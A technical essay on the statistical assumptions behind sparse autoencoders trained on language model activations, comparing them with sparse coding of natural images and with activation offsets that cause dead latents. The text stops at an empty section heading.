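# Distributional assumptions behind sparse autoencoder training on language model activations

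## What a sparse autoencoder assumes about its data

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger network as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers train SAEs mostly on language models, in the hope that each direction stands for something a person can name. Some do; for example, *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) mentions hidden units that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge and to Hebrew script. The method comes from sparse coding, which neuroscientists developed in the 1990s to describe photographs of natural scenes, and it makes the same statistical assumptions about its data. Testing whether the internal states of language models meet these assumptions requires a precise statement of them, which the SAE's training loss provides.

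The training data for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are activations from a language model. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it back to them. An activation is the value of the residual stream for one token at one layer. It is a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ ranges from several hundred in small models to many thousands in large ones. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the residual streams of GPT-2 small and GPT-4. The largest SAE had 16 million hidden units.

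Single coordinates of an activation seldom have a clear meaning. The working hypothesis is that a model represents each concept as a direction, or feature, and adds up the features of the concepts present. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill et al., 2025) illustrates this with an image network, whose vector for a picture of an elephant and a pink ball is close to the sum of its vectors for separate pictures of each. A model with more concepts than coordinates cannot give every concept a perpendicular direction, so the features overlap, which is called superposition. An observer can still tell overlapping features apart if only a few are present at a time, because under conditions given by the theory of compressed sensing, a short vector determines a much longer one that is mostly zeros.

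### The encoder, the decoder and three activation rules

An SAE has one hidden layer. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a code $z$ of $m$ non-negative numbers, one for each hidden unit, or latent. The decoder turns the code back into an approximate activation $\hat x$. In the baseline version that Gao and colleagues used,

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(x-b)+c\big), \qquad \hat x = Dz + b .$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and sets negative ones to zero. Each row of $W$ is the encoder direction that detects one latent, and each column $d_i$ of $D$ is the decoder direction that the latent adds to the output. The columns together form the dictionary, and $m$ is usually much larger than $d$. Training adjusts the two matrices and the offsets $b$ and $c$ to minimise, averaged over a large sample of tokens,

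$$\mathcal L = \|x-\hat x\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1 .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' values, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between reducing this sum and reducing the error. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still combines a reconstruction term with a sparsity term.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) describes two awkward properties of the L1 penalty. First, halving every latent's value and doubling the length of every decoder direction halves the penalty without changing the output, so training has to hold the decoder directions at unit length or weight the penalty by their lengths. Second, the penalty depends on how large the active latents are as well as how many there are, so it pulls their values below what the best reconstruction would need.

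Two newer rules avoid the pull. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W(x-b)\big).$$

It fixes the number of active latents directly, so the main loss is the squared error alone. JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold $\theta$:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(u) = u\,H(u-\theta),$$

where $u$ is the latent's value before the rule and $H$ is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. Its penalty is $\lambda\|z\|_0$, the count of active latents. Suppose that a latent's input is high when its feature is present, and low but sometimes still positive when the feature is absent. A plain ReLU then lets some false alarms through. A lower offset $c$ would silence them, at the price of understating every true detection. A threshold removes the false alarms and leaves the true values intact.

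### The loss as a probability model

Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, set out how to read such a loss as a statement about probabilities, for the image-coding method that he had developed with David Field. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, and Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, apply the reading to SAEs. It starts from a story about where an activation comes from:

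$$x = b + Dz + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Some process draws a sparse code $z$, multiplies it by the dictionary and adds Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Given the code, the negative log-probability of the activation is then the squared error, up to a scale and a constant:

$$-\log p(x\mid z) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|x-b-Dz\|_2^2 + \text{const}.$$

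The story also needs a prior, that is, a distribution for the code before anyone has seen the activation. Let each coefficient follow an exponential distribution with rate $\alpha$, independently of the others, so that $p(z_i)=\alpha e^{-\alpha z_i}$ for $z_i\ge 0$. Its negative logarithm is $\alpha z_i$ plus a constant, and summing over latents gives the L1 penalty. Bayes' rule says that the probability of the code given the activation is proportional to the product of the two, so their negative logarithms add. Multiplying the sum by $2\sigma^2$ gives

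$$\|x-b-Dz\|_2^2 + 2\sigma^2\alpha\,\|z\|_1 + \text{const},$$

which is the SAE loss with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2\alpha$. For a fixed dictionary, the code that minimises the loss is the most probable code. If coefficients may take either sign, the matching prior is the Laplace distribution, an exponential mirrored around zero. Lubana and colleagues write Laplace for the ReLU version too, but a ReLU cannot output a negative number, and on the positive side alone the distribution is exponential.

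The choice of prior determines what kind of code results. With a Gaussian prior, the penalty would be a sum of squares, and the best code would be a linear function of the data that puts a little weight on almost every direction. In *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*, Lewicki and Sejnowski fitted a 64-sample stretch of speech with 128 basis vectors, using first a Gaussian and then a Laplace prior. The Gaussian prior needed many more large coefficients.

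The penalty produces exact zeros, as can be seen in the simple case where the decoder directions are perpendicular and of unit length. Each latent can then be solved for separately, by minimising $(a-z_i)^2+\lambda z_i$ over $z_i \ge 0$, where $a = d_i\cdot(x-b)$. The solution is $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-\lambda/2)$, which is zero whenever $a \le \lambda/2$. This is a ReLU encoder with an offset of $-\lambda/2$, and it shrinks every active latent by $\lambda/2$. JumpReLU and TopK remove this shrinkage. If the penalty is instead on the number of nonzero latents, the solution is JumpReLU, with $z_i = a$ when $a$ exceeds $\sqrt\lambda$ and $z_i = 0$ otherwise. Fixing the number of active latents at $k$ gives TopK.

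In practice, dictionaries have more directions than the space has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be perpendicular and one pass through an encoder no longer gives the code with the lowest loss. Mencattini and colleagues follow earlier work in measuring this shortfall as an amortisation gap, which is the loss at the encoder's code minus the lowest loss any code could reach with the same dictionary. The gap is never negative, and an encoder that applies a single linear map and then a simple rule often leaves it above zero.

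Learning the dictionary involves a second approximation, which is to use only the most probable code for each activation. A full likelihood would average over every code that could have produced the activation, but Olshausen notes that this integral is intractable. The approximation is reasonable when the noise is small, because the peak at the most probable code then dominates the integral. Without the averaging, though, nothing stops the dictionary vectors from growing, so his algorithm, like an L1-trained SAE, has to normalise them.

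Lubana and colleagues describe priors for TopK and JumpReLU that, unlike the exponential, do not favour small active values over large ones. TopK corresponds to picking $k$ latents at random, with every set equally likely, and drawing each one's value from a flat distribution. JumpReLU is similar, except that the number of active latents varies and each additional one lowers the probability by a constant factor. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) starts from a different prior to arrive at TopK, with a lump of probability at exactly zero and a smooth density above it. Finding the most probable code under that prior means searching through combinations of latents, and TopK replaces this search by fixing the number of active latents.

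### The assumptions

Read this way, the loss contains seven assumptions about activations.

1. A typical activation lies near zero after the subtraction of $b$. When no latent is active the reconstruction is exactly $b$, so $b$ is the origin from which the sparse sum starts. If it misses part of an offset that all tokens share, some latents have to fire on nearly every token to supply the rest.

2. Activations have a comparable scale across tokens. One noise variance and one $\lambda$ serve them all. Make an activation and its code ten times larger and the squared error grows a hundredfold, the L1 penalty only tenfold, so a handful of very long activations can dominate the training.

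3. Errors matter equally in all directions. The noise has covariance $\sigma^2 I$, and an error of a given length costs the same whether it falls along a direction that strongly affects the model's next prediction or along one that hardly affects it.

4. The coefficients are heavy-tailed. Lewicki and Olshausen (1999), in *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes*, ask of a sparse prior that it have a high peak around zero and heavy tails: a coefficient is rarely active, and when it is, it can be large.

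5. Few features are active on any one token, out of the many in the dictionary. TopK adds that the number is the same for every token, whereas ReLU and JumpReLU let it vary.

6. Features vary independently of one another, because the prior is a product with one factor per latent. This is stronger than zero correlation. In an example from Hyvärinen and Oja's *Independent Component Analysis* (2000), a pair of variables takes the values $(0,1)$, $(0,-1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ with equal probability. The two are uncorrelated, yet whenever one is non-zero the other must be zero.

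7. Tokens are independent of one another, because the loss is a sum over tokens and the prior is therefore a product over tokens.

An SAE will lower its loss on any data, and may reconstruct it well, even when one of these assumptions is false. But there is then no justification for treating the dictionary as the set of causes behind the activations. Preprocessing can change the offset, the scale and the relative weight of directions, but the data must already have heavy tails, sparse activity and independence.

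The encoder adds its own geometric assumptions. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so Hindupur and colleagues argue that it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from the rest. TopK keeps only the most strongly activated latents and separates concepts by angle. It works better for concepts that no single flat boundary can isolate, but because it fixes the number of active latents, it suits concepts that all need the same number. So two SAEs with different encoders can find different concepts in the same activations, even when their losses are similar.

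### Three meanings of "low-dimensional"

People often justify sparse methods by saying that the data are low-dimensional. "Low-dimensional" has three meanings, and sparse coding requires the data to be low-dimensional in only one of these senses.

The data can vary along few linear directions overall. The covariance matrix, $C=\mathbb E[(x-\mu)(x-\mu)^\top]$, where $\mu$ is the average activation, records the variance of each coordinate and how each pair of coordinates varies together. Its eigenvectors, called the principal components, are perpendicular axes. The first lies along the direction of greatest variance, and each later one lies along the direction of greatest remaining variance. If a few components hold nearly all the variance, the data lie close to a flat subspace and can be compressed without a sparse dictionary.

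It can also mean that the data lie on a curved surface of low dimension. Hindupur and colleagues cite the days of the week, which language models place around a circle. One number is enough to describe a position on the circle, but the circle spans two linear dimensions, and a curve with more bends could span hundreds. Lubana and colleagues prove that if an SAE has fewer active latents than the dimension of the surface, and its reconstruction error is low, then some neighbouring points must use different sets of latents, so the code breaks the smooth surface into patches.

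Sparse coding relies on each sample having few active directions. For example, activations with 1,000 coordinates might be built from a dictionary of 10,000 directions spread evenly through the space, with 50 active on any token. Each activation would lie in a 50-dimensional subspace, but different tokens would use different subspaces. Together, the activations would fill all 1,000 dimensions with roughly equal variance, so no principal component would be worth discarding.

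A code can also be linearly low-dimensional without being sparse. Lubana and colleagues built an SAE variant that splits each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a novel remainder. On Gemma-2-2B, about 2,000 dictionary elements took part in the predictable code, but its effective rank, a count of the directions that carry substantial variance, was only 20 to 30.

The linear sense still matters for judging a dictionary's size. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) calls a code overcomplete when it has more elements than the input has effective dimensions. If activations with 1,000 coordinates vary along only 100 directions, a dictionary of 500 elements is already overcomplete by that definition.

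### Covariance, kurtosis and the Gaussian cloud

A two-dimensional example shows what can and cannot be learned about a dictionary from covariance. The dictionary has two directions, $d_1=(1,0)$ and $d_2=(0.6,0.8)$, with independent coefficients $s_1$ and $s_2$. Each coefficient is zero with probability 0.9 and otherwise $+\sqrt{10}$ or $-\sqrt{10}$ with equal probability, so its variance is 1. (SAE codes are non-negative, but allowing both signs keeps the arithmetic simple.) Of the points $x=s_1d_1+s_2d_2$, 81% are at the origin, 18% are elsewhere on the lines through the origin along $d_1$ and $d_2$, and 1% are off those lines, so both dictionary directions are visible in a plot of the points.

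The covariance matrix is

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}.$$

The principal components point along $(2,1)$, with variance 1.6, and along $(1,-2)$, with variance 0.4. Neither component is a dictionary direction, and the larger one lies exactly midway between $d_1$ and $d_2$. The covariance is the sum of the contributions from $d_1$ and $d_2$, and we cannot separate them using the covariance alone.

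Excess kurtosis can. For a centred variable $y$ it is

$$\frac{\mathbb E[y^4]}{(\mathbb E[y^2])^2}-3,$$

which is zero for a Gaussian, 3 for a Laplace distribution and $-1.2$ for a uniform one. Large positive values go with a spike at zero and rare large values. Each coefficient in the example has an excess kurtosis of $10-3=7$. Along either principal component, where the two coefficients mix in equal parts, it is 3.5. Along $(0.8,-0.6)$, which is perpendicular to $d_2$ and so picks up $s_1$ alone, it is 7 again. (That vector would be a good encoder direction for the first latent, and it is not the decoder direction $d_1$.) Mixing independent variables makes them more Gaussian, as the central limit theorem leads one to expect, so a search for the least Gaussian projections can find the original coefficients. Hyvärinen and Oja build independent component analysis, a close relative of sparse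 coding, on this principle.

Kurtosis does not measure sparsity as such. A coefficient that is zero two-thirds of the time and otherwise $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability has an excess kurtosis of zero, the same as a Gaussian.

Now give the two coefficients Gaussian distributions, still with variance 1. The covariance matrix is the same as before, and so are the principal components, but the excess kurtosis is zero in every direction. Whitening, a linear change of coordinates that gives all directions equal variance and no correlation, turns the data into a round cloud with density

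$$p(x_1,x_2)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\exp\!\left(-\frac{x_1^2+x_2^2}{2}\right).$$

The joint density of independent Gaussian components with zero mean and equal variance depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotating the data leaves this distribution unchanged, so the components' original directions cannot be recovered from it. Hyvärinen and Oja give this as the reason independent component analysis cannot work on Gaussian components, though it can tolerate a single one.

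The same argument applies to an SAE. Suppose a dictionary reaches the lowest possible loss on whitened Gaussian data. If we apply the same rotation to the data, the encoder and decoder directions, and $b$, the codes and the lengths of the errors don't change. The rotated data have the same distribution as the original data, so the rotated dictionary has the same expected loss as the original one. Infinitely many dictionaries therefore achieve the lowest loss, and the random initial weights determine which one training finds.

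A larger dictionary does not make the features recoverable if their coefficients are Gaussian. If $x=b+Dz+\varepsilon$ with independent Gaussian coefficients of unit variance, then $x$ is itself Gaussian with covariance $DD^\top+\sigma^2I$, and every dictionary with the same $DD^\top$ fits equally well. One such dictionary contains only the principal components, scaled by their standard deviations, so the data cannot determine even the number of features. Lewicki and Olshausen chose a non-Gaussian prior for images because a model with a Gaussian prior cannot describe any structure beyond the covariance.

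A learning algorithm can recover the directions that generated the data when their coefficients are heavy-tailed, even if there are more directions than dimensions. Lewicki and Sejnowski generated two-dimensional data from three or four directions, drawing the coefficients from an exponential distribution, which is the prior that an L1 penalty implies for non-negative codes. Their algorithm started from random vectors and usually converged within 20 steps. The learned directions matched the true ones in every case, though the algorithm estimated their lengths less precisely. The data were constructed to fit the model's assumptions, with independent coefficients and no offset.

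## Why sparse coding works for images

Sparse coding finds a consistent dictionary in photographs, even though photographs aren't made by combining dictionary elements with independent coefficients. The elements it finds are small striped patches, each with its own position, orientation and stripe width. They resemble the patterns that excite simple cells, which are neurons in the mammalian primary visual cortex. This result is the main precedent for training SAEs on activations, so it matters which statistics of photographs produced it.

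### Power and phase

Any greyscale photograph is a sum of gratings. Each grating has a spatial frequency (the number of cycles across the picture), an orientation, an amplitude, and a phase, which sets where its light and dark bars fall. Its power is its squared amplitude. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, measured the power in six photographs of scenes in England and Greece without buildings or roads, and found that it fell roughly as $1/f^2$, where $f$ is the frequency. Ruderman and Bialek, in *Statistics of Natural Images*, photographed woods in New Jersey and found an exponent of 1.81 instead of 2, over a frequency range of about 300-fold.

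There is a physical reason to expect this. Scenes contain objects at all distances, so no particular size in the picture should be special. Doubling the viewing distance doubles the frequency of every pattern. For the statistics to stay the same, the total power between $f$ and $2f$ must not depend on $f$. Frequencies of size $\nu$ form a circle of circumference $2\pi\nu$ in the plane of all gratings, so the condition on the power $g(\nu)$ is

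$$\int_f^{2f} g(\nu)\,2\pi\nu\,d\nu = \text{const}.$$

The solution is $g(\nu)=k/\nu^2$, which makes the integral $2\pi k\ln 2$ at every $f$. Field gives the night sky and a field of grass as examples of scenes that would not follow this rule.

If the statistics of images are the same at every position, their principal components are close to gratings, and the variances of the components follow the power spectrum. A few coarse gratings then account for most of the variance. Keeping only those gives a code with fewer elements than the input, but the reconstructed images are blurry. Field (1994), in *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, calls this a compact code and contrasts it with a sparse distributed code, which does not reduce the number of elements. In a sparse distributed code, all elements are equally likely to respond over many images, but only a few respond to any one image.

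The power spectrum contains no information about phase, and edges depend on phase. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, point out that gratings of many frequencies have their phases aligned at a sharp edge. They also tested whether the statistics of pixel pairs are enough to capture oriented lines. They recorded the joint distribution of all pairs of pixels within a radius of eight pixels in an image of squiggly lines, then flipped pixels in an artificial image until its pair statistics were similar. The oriented lines did not appear. When they matched the joint distribution of 3×3 blocks instead, the local oriented structure did appear. Principal components also fail to capture this structure. Noise with the power spectrum of photographs and random phases gives components that look identical to those of real scenes.

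Field's earlier paper shows why the best code depends on the images. If one pixel in a hundred is lit, a code of single pixels needs only 1% of its coefficients, while a code of gratings needs almost all of them. For a 256×256 image made from ten gratings, the grating code needs ten of its 65,536 coefficients and the pixel code needs a large share. To find where photographs fall between these extremes, Field used filters that respond to a limited region and a limited band of frequencies. A narrower band requires a larger filter. Field varied the bandwidth, kept the number of filters about constant, and measured how much of the response variance came from the most active few per cent. That share was generally highest at bandwidths of 0.5 to 1.5 octaves, where an octave is a doubling of frequency. Simple cells have bandwidths in the same range. Field used only six photographs and acknowledged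 that they prove little, but in the later study, which used 55 calibrated scenes, the kurtosis of the responses also peaked at the bandwidths of cortical cells.

### Olshausen and Field's experiment

Field had chosen the form of the filters in advance. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, learned them from the data. Their algorithm describes a patch $I(x,y)$ as a weighted sum of dictionary elements $\phi_i(x,y)$ and minimises

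$$E=\sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2+\lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right).$$

This has the same two parts as the SAE loss, but the coefficients $a_i$ can be positive or negative, and there is no encoder. For each patch, the algorithm searches for the coefficients step by step until a step changes $E$ by less than 1%, then adjusts the dictionary.

The penalty $S$ encodes the prior. Olshausen and Field tried $|x|$, the L1 penalty; $\log(1+x^2)$, which corresponds to a Cauchy distribution; and $-e^{-x^2}$, which corresponds to no standard distribution. All three gave similar dictionaries, so the result does not depend on the exact shape of the prior. The algorithm also recovered the known components of artificial images made from sparse mixtures of single pixels, gratings or localised striped patches, even though the striped patches were not orthogonal to one another.

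For the main experiment they cut 16×16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, each 512×512 pixels. They first filtered the photographs, multiplying the amplitude at each frequency by

$$R(f)=f\,e^{-(f/f_0)^4},\qquad f_0=200\text{ cycles per picture}.$$

The factor $f$ cancels the natural $1/f$ fall in amplitude and so whitens the image. Without this factor, the squared error would mostly reflect the coarse gratings, because they have the most variance. The exponential is a low-pass filter that leaves 94% of the whitened amplitude at 100 cycles per picture, 37% at 200 and 7% at 256, the highest frequency that a row of 512 pixels can represent. Olshausen and Field included it to remove artefacts of the square pixel grid, which can hold finer gratings along its diagonals than along its rows. They therefore suppressed the finest gratings, where they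 had reason to distrust the data, instead of equalising all directions.

The dictionary had 192 elements, which started as random patterns. After training on about 400,000 patches, the great majority had become localised, oriented and selective for a band of frequencies. Their average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 for simple cells, and their average length-to-width ratio was 1.3, compared with about 2 for simple cells. The dictionary had fewer elements than the input had pixels (256), although the low-pass filter had reduced the number of dimensions that mattered. In 1997, Olshausen and Field turned to overcomplete dictionaries, the usual kind in SAEs.

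Training the dictionary also made the coefficients sparser. With a reconstruction error of 10% of the image variance, the learned dictionary's coefficients had a kurtosis of 20 and an entropy of 4.0 bits. With the same penalty setting, the initial random dictionary's coefficients had a kurtosis of 7.0 and an entropy of 4.6 bits. The search pushes small coefficients towards zero with any dictionary, and this alone makes their distribution heavy-tailed, so only the rise in kurtosis from 7 to 20 is evidence for the learned elements.

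Whitening mattered more when the algorithm was biologically constrained so that each connection between neurons could use only information available at that connection. Dodds (2018), in *Statistical learning models of sensory processing and implications of biological constraints*, found that such a network needs whitened input to learn sparse features. SAEs don't have this constraint, because gradient descent updates every weight using information about the whole error.

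### Edges or changing contrast

Filter outputs on photographs have heavy tails even when the filters are not learned. Ruderman and Bialek applied a 2×2-pixel filter to their woodland scenes, and the distribution of its output had exponential tails over nearly four orders of magnitude in probability. They report that almost any small filter produces similar tails if it does not respond to uniform brightness.

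Edges are one possible explanation for the heavy tails in filter outputs. Surfaces are mostly smooth, so a filter that compares neighbouring pixels usually returns a value close to zero. It returns a large value where one object ends and another begins. On this account, the heavy tails come from sparse causes in the world, which a dictionary might recover.

In 1996 Roland Baddeley proposed that filter responses to photographs could have a sharp peak and long tails because contrast varies from place to place, without any sparse set of causes. Suppose that responses are Gaussian within every region, with a small variance in flat regions and a large one in busy regions. When the responses are pooled, the flat regions produce the sharp peak and the busy ones produce the long tails.

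Ruderman and Bialek found the same effect in music. The amplitudes in five minutes of "The Blue Danube" have an almost exactly exponential distribution, because quiet passages contribute to the peak and loud ones to the tails. To even out the equivalent of volume in their photographs, they subtracted the mean of the surrounding 5×5 pixels from each pixel and divided by the local standard deviation. The resulting distribution was close to Gaussian.

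Baddeley also objected that a search for kurtosis alone would pick a poor filter. The filter with the highest kurtosis in his tests was the difference of two neighbouring pixels, which also had the worst signal-to-noise ratio. Olshausen and Field's algorithm avoids this problem because its dictionary must also reconstruct the whole patch. But Baddeley's first objection, that a heavy-tailed response is weak evidence that a filter has found any structure in the images, still applies.

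Wainwright and Simoncelli (1999), in *Scale Mixtures of Gaussians and the Statistics of Natural Images*, turned varying contrast into a probability model. A Gaussian scale mixture is a Gaussian vector $u$ multiplied by a random scale:

$$y=\sqrt{v}\,u,\qquad v>0,\quad v\text{ independent of }u.$$

Take the projection of $y$ on any direction $w$, and let $\tau^2$ be the variance of $w\cdot u$. The second moment of the projection is $\tau^2\,\mathbb E[v]$ and the fourth is $3\tau^4\,\mathbb E[v^2]$, so its excess kurtosis is

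$$\frac{3\,\mathbb E[v^2]}{(\mathbb E[v])^2}-3=\frac{3\,\mathrm{Var}(v)}{(\mathbb E[v])^2}.$$

The excess kurtosis does not depend on the direction. If $v$ is 1 for half of the patches and 9 for the other half, it is $3\times16/25=1.92$. These data therefore have no peaks of kurtosis to identify the coefficients, unlike the two-direction example in the previous section. After whitening, a Gaussian scale mixture is spherically symmetric, so it has no preferred dictionary, like a Gaussian, despite its heavy tails. Activations could have heavy tails for the same reason if their lengths vary from token to token.

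The shared scale also makes the projections dependent. For whitened $u$, two perpendicular projections are uncorrelated, but the covariance of their squares is $\mathrm{Var}(v)$, so large magnitudes tend to occur together. Wainwright and Simoncelli found both effects in wavelet coefficients (the responses of localised filters of several sizes) and reported that the model describes both accurately. They also derived an estimate of the hidden scale, and dividing the coefficients by it made them roughly Gaussian.

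Wainwright and Simoncelli connect the scale to local image structure. An edge, for example, can raise the contrast of a region. Different filters applied to the same patch can also have different scales, and Schwartz, Sejnowski and Dayan, in *Assignment of Multiplicative Mixtures in Natural Images*, infer from the data which filters share one. If separate groups of filters have separate scales, a projection that mixes the groups has lighter tails than one that stays within a group. The tails then depend on the direction of the projection, but the data identify only the groups, not the individual filters within them.

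### How much the oriented filters gain

If sparse causes explain photographs, filters aligned with those causes should be much less dependent on one another than arbitrary uncorrelated filters. The usual measure of dependence is the multi-information,

$$I(y)=\sum_j h(y_j)-h(y),$$

where $h$ is entropy. It is zero only when the responses $y_j$ are independent. Bethge (2006), in *Factorial coding of natural images*, compared several linear transforms that remove correlations, on patches from 2×2 to 16×16 pixels. Their reductions in multi-information differed by 5% or less. Independent component analysis (ICA), which produces oriented filters, never gained more than an extra 2%.

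Earlier studies had reported far larger gains from learned filters. Lewicki and Olshausen reported an improvement of 15 to 20%, and a study of colour images reported more than 100%. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2008), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, therefore repeated the comparison on the same colour images, using 7×7 patches. Their baseline, random whitening (whitening followed by a random rotation), removed 4.07 bits of multi-information per component from colour patches and 3.13 bits from grey ones. ICA removed another 0.13 and 0.08 bits, or 3.2% and 2.4% of its total reduction. Eichhorn and colleagues could not reproduce the colour result. They attribute part of the disagreement with Lewicki and Olshausen to preprocessing, because a filter had already removed much of the ordinary correlation from those images. The comparison therefore, they say, understated what decorrelation achieves.

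They then fitted a model in which whitened patches are spread evenly in all directions and only the distribution of their lengths is free. This model has two parameters, compared with 10,440 in the ICA model for colour patches, but it still described new colour patches better. It scored 1.67 bits per component, against 1.78 for ICA and 1.95 for random whitening (lower is better). For grey patches, the figures were 1.65, 1.85 and 1.94.

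Eichhorn and colleagues tested for dependence between the ICA coefficients by shuffling each one separately across patches. This preserves each coefficient's distribution but destroys any dependence between them. They then converted the shuffled coefficients into responses of randomly rotated filters. In real patches, such responses are heavy-tailed, with an entropy about 0.1 bits below that of a Gaussian with the same variance. After shuffling, the gap was 0.001 bits. Each response is a sum of many coefficients, so it should look Gaussian if the coefficients are independent. The heavy tails in real patches therefore mean that the ICA coefficients depend on one another.

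When Eichhorn and colleagues rounded the coefficients to save storage, principal components also needed up to 1 bit per component less than ICA's oriented filters for the same squared reconstruction error. The principal components are perpendicular in pixel space, so rounding errors distort the image less.

The percentages in these results are small partly because neighbouring pixels are so strongly correlated that any decorrelating transform removes a great deal of redundancy. ICA's gain is larger relative to what remains after whitening. The outputs of random filters have about 0.1 bits less entropy than a Gaussian, and ICA lowers the entropy by a further 0.08 to 0.13 bits, which roughly doubles the difference. The gain was stable across ten separate samples, and there would have been none if the whitened data were spherically symmetric. Photographs therefore have preferred directions,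 although their varying contrast accounts for more of their non-Gaussian shape.

The comparison also covers only transforms with as many filters as dimensions. It doesn't rule out a larger gain from an overcomplete dictionary whose coefficients come from a search, as in Olshausen and Field's method. Horace Barlow, whose work had inspired the search for codes with little redundancy, concluded in *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001) that the original idea had put too much weight on compression. A dictionary can be useful because its elements correspond to things in the scene, even if it saves few bits, but researchers then have to establish that correspondence by other means.

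### The corresponding claims about activations

Each finding about photographs suggests a claim about activations that one can test.

| Property of photographs | Evidence | Corresponding claim about activations |
|---|---|---|
| Power falls roughly as $1/f^2$, as expected if no scale is special | Field's six photographs; Ruderman and Bialek's exponent of 1.81 | Variance falls steadily across the principal components, and the weak ones still carry signal |
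| Responses to small filters have heavy tails | Ruderman and Bialek's woodland scenes; Field's 55 scenes | Projections of activations have positive excess kurtosis |
| Contrast varies from place to place | Dividing by local contrast makes responses nearly Gaussian (Ruderman and Bialek; Wainwright and Simoncelli) | Differences in length between tokens account for part of the heavy tails |
| Some directions have heavier tails than others | Kurtosis of 20 for learned elements and 7.0 for random ones (Olshausen and Field); ICA's small, stable gain (Eichhorn and colleagues) | Some directions have heavier tails than random directions do after whitening |
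| A few elements describe each patch | Olshausen and Field's sparse codes, with an error of 10% of the variance | A few features describe each token |
| Learned coefficients remain dependent | The shuffling test of Eichhorn and colleagues | Latents remain dependent after training |

The parallel between images and language model activations is incomplete because activations have no pixel grid. Pixels have neighbours, so a dictionary element learned from images can have a position and an orientation, and Olshausen and Field could recognise edges by looking at the elements. They also used the grid to decide which frequencies to suppress. The coordinates of an activation have no meaningful order, so there is no spatial frequency to whiten by and no obvious way to apply a low-pass filter.

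Edges are rare in photographs because photographs show solid objects with smooth surfaces. The cause of sparsity in language model activations is unknown. The proposed cause is that the model represents only a few concepts at a time, but this is the hypothesis that the sparse autoencoder is supposed to help test.

Eichhorn and colleagues judged image reconstructions by squared pixel error for simplicity, while noting that what matters in an image changes with an animal's goals. Activations have an advantage here, because a researcher can feed a reconstructed activation to the language model's remaining layers and measure how much the next-token prediction changes.

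## Measuring the mean offset and centring the activations

Olshausen and Field's whitening filter sets the amplitude at zero frequency to zero, so it removed each photograph's average brightness before learning began. SAE training has no such step unless a researcher adds one. Activations can share an offset, a vector present on every token regardless of the text, and a large offset breaks the assumption that a typical activation lies near zero after subtracting $b$. The offset is worth measuring first, because measuring it takes one pass over a sample and a large offset can leave most of a dictionary unused before training begins.

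In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained SAEs with the same configuration on language, vision, protein and genomic models and counted the dead latents, those that fire on no input in a large sample. Almost no latents were dead in SAEs trained on GPT-2, compared with 72% for AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. The rate also varied within models. In ESM3, a protein language model, it was over 80% in early layers and under 20% in later ones.

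In the layers with many dead latents, a few coordinates had large, nearly constant values on every token. Simon and colleagues call these dimension-level outliers. Most earlier research on outliers studied token-level ones, which are extreme values on particular tokens.

### The shift and the signal

Suppose that $b$ and $c$ are both zero at the start of training. The input to latent $i$, before the activation rule, is then the dot product of its encoder direction $w_i$ with the activation, and it splits into two parts:

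$$w_i\cdot x = \underbrace{w_i\cdot\mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i\cdot(x-\mu)}_{\text{signal}} .$$

The shift measures how well the latent's direction lines up with the average activation $\mu$. It is the same for every token, so only the signal depends on the text.

Suppose one coordinate is about 1,000 on every token, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on the large coordinate gets a shift of $+10$. Its encoder direction has unit length, so its signal has a standard deviation of about 1, and the latent fires on every token. A latent with a weight of $-0.01$ gets a shift of $-10$ and never fires. Only latents nearly perpendicular to $\mu$ respond to differences between tokens.

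Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the offset by

$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|},$$

where $\sigma$ is the list of the coordinates' standard deviations. The square of $\|\sigma\|$ is the total variance, which is also the sum of the diagonal of the covariance matrix $C$. The average squared length of an activation is $\|\mu\|^2+\|\sigma\|^2$, and the offset accounts for a share $\gamma^2/(1+\gamma^2)$ of it. That is half at $\gamma=1$ and 96% at $\gamma=5$.

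The offset can therefore make an SAE's reconstruction look better than it is. At $\gamma=5$, an SAE that outputs $\mu$ for every token has an error of only 4% of the average squared length, even though it captures none of the differences between tokens. Gao and colleagues avoid this by dividing an SAE's error by the error of always predicting the mean activation.

### Predicting the share of dead latents

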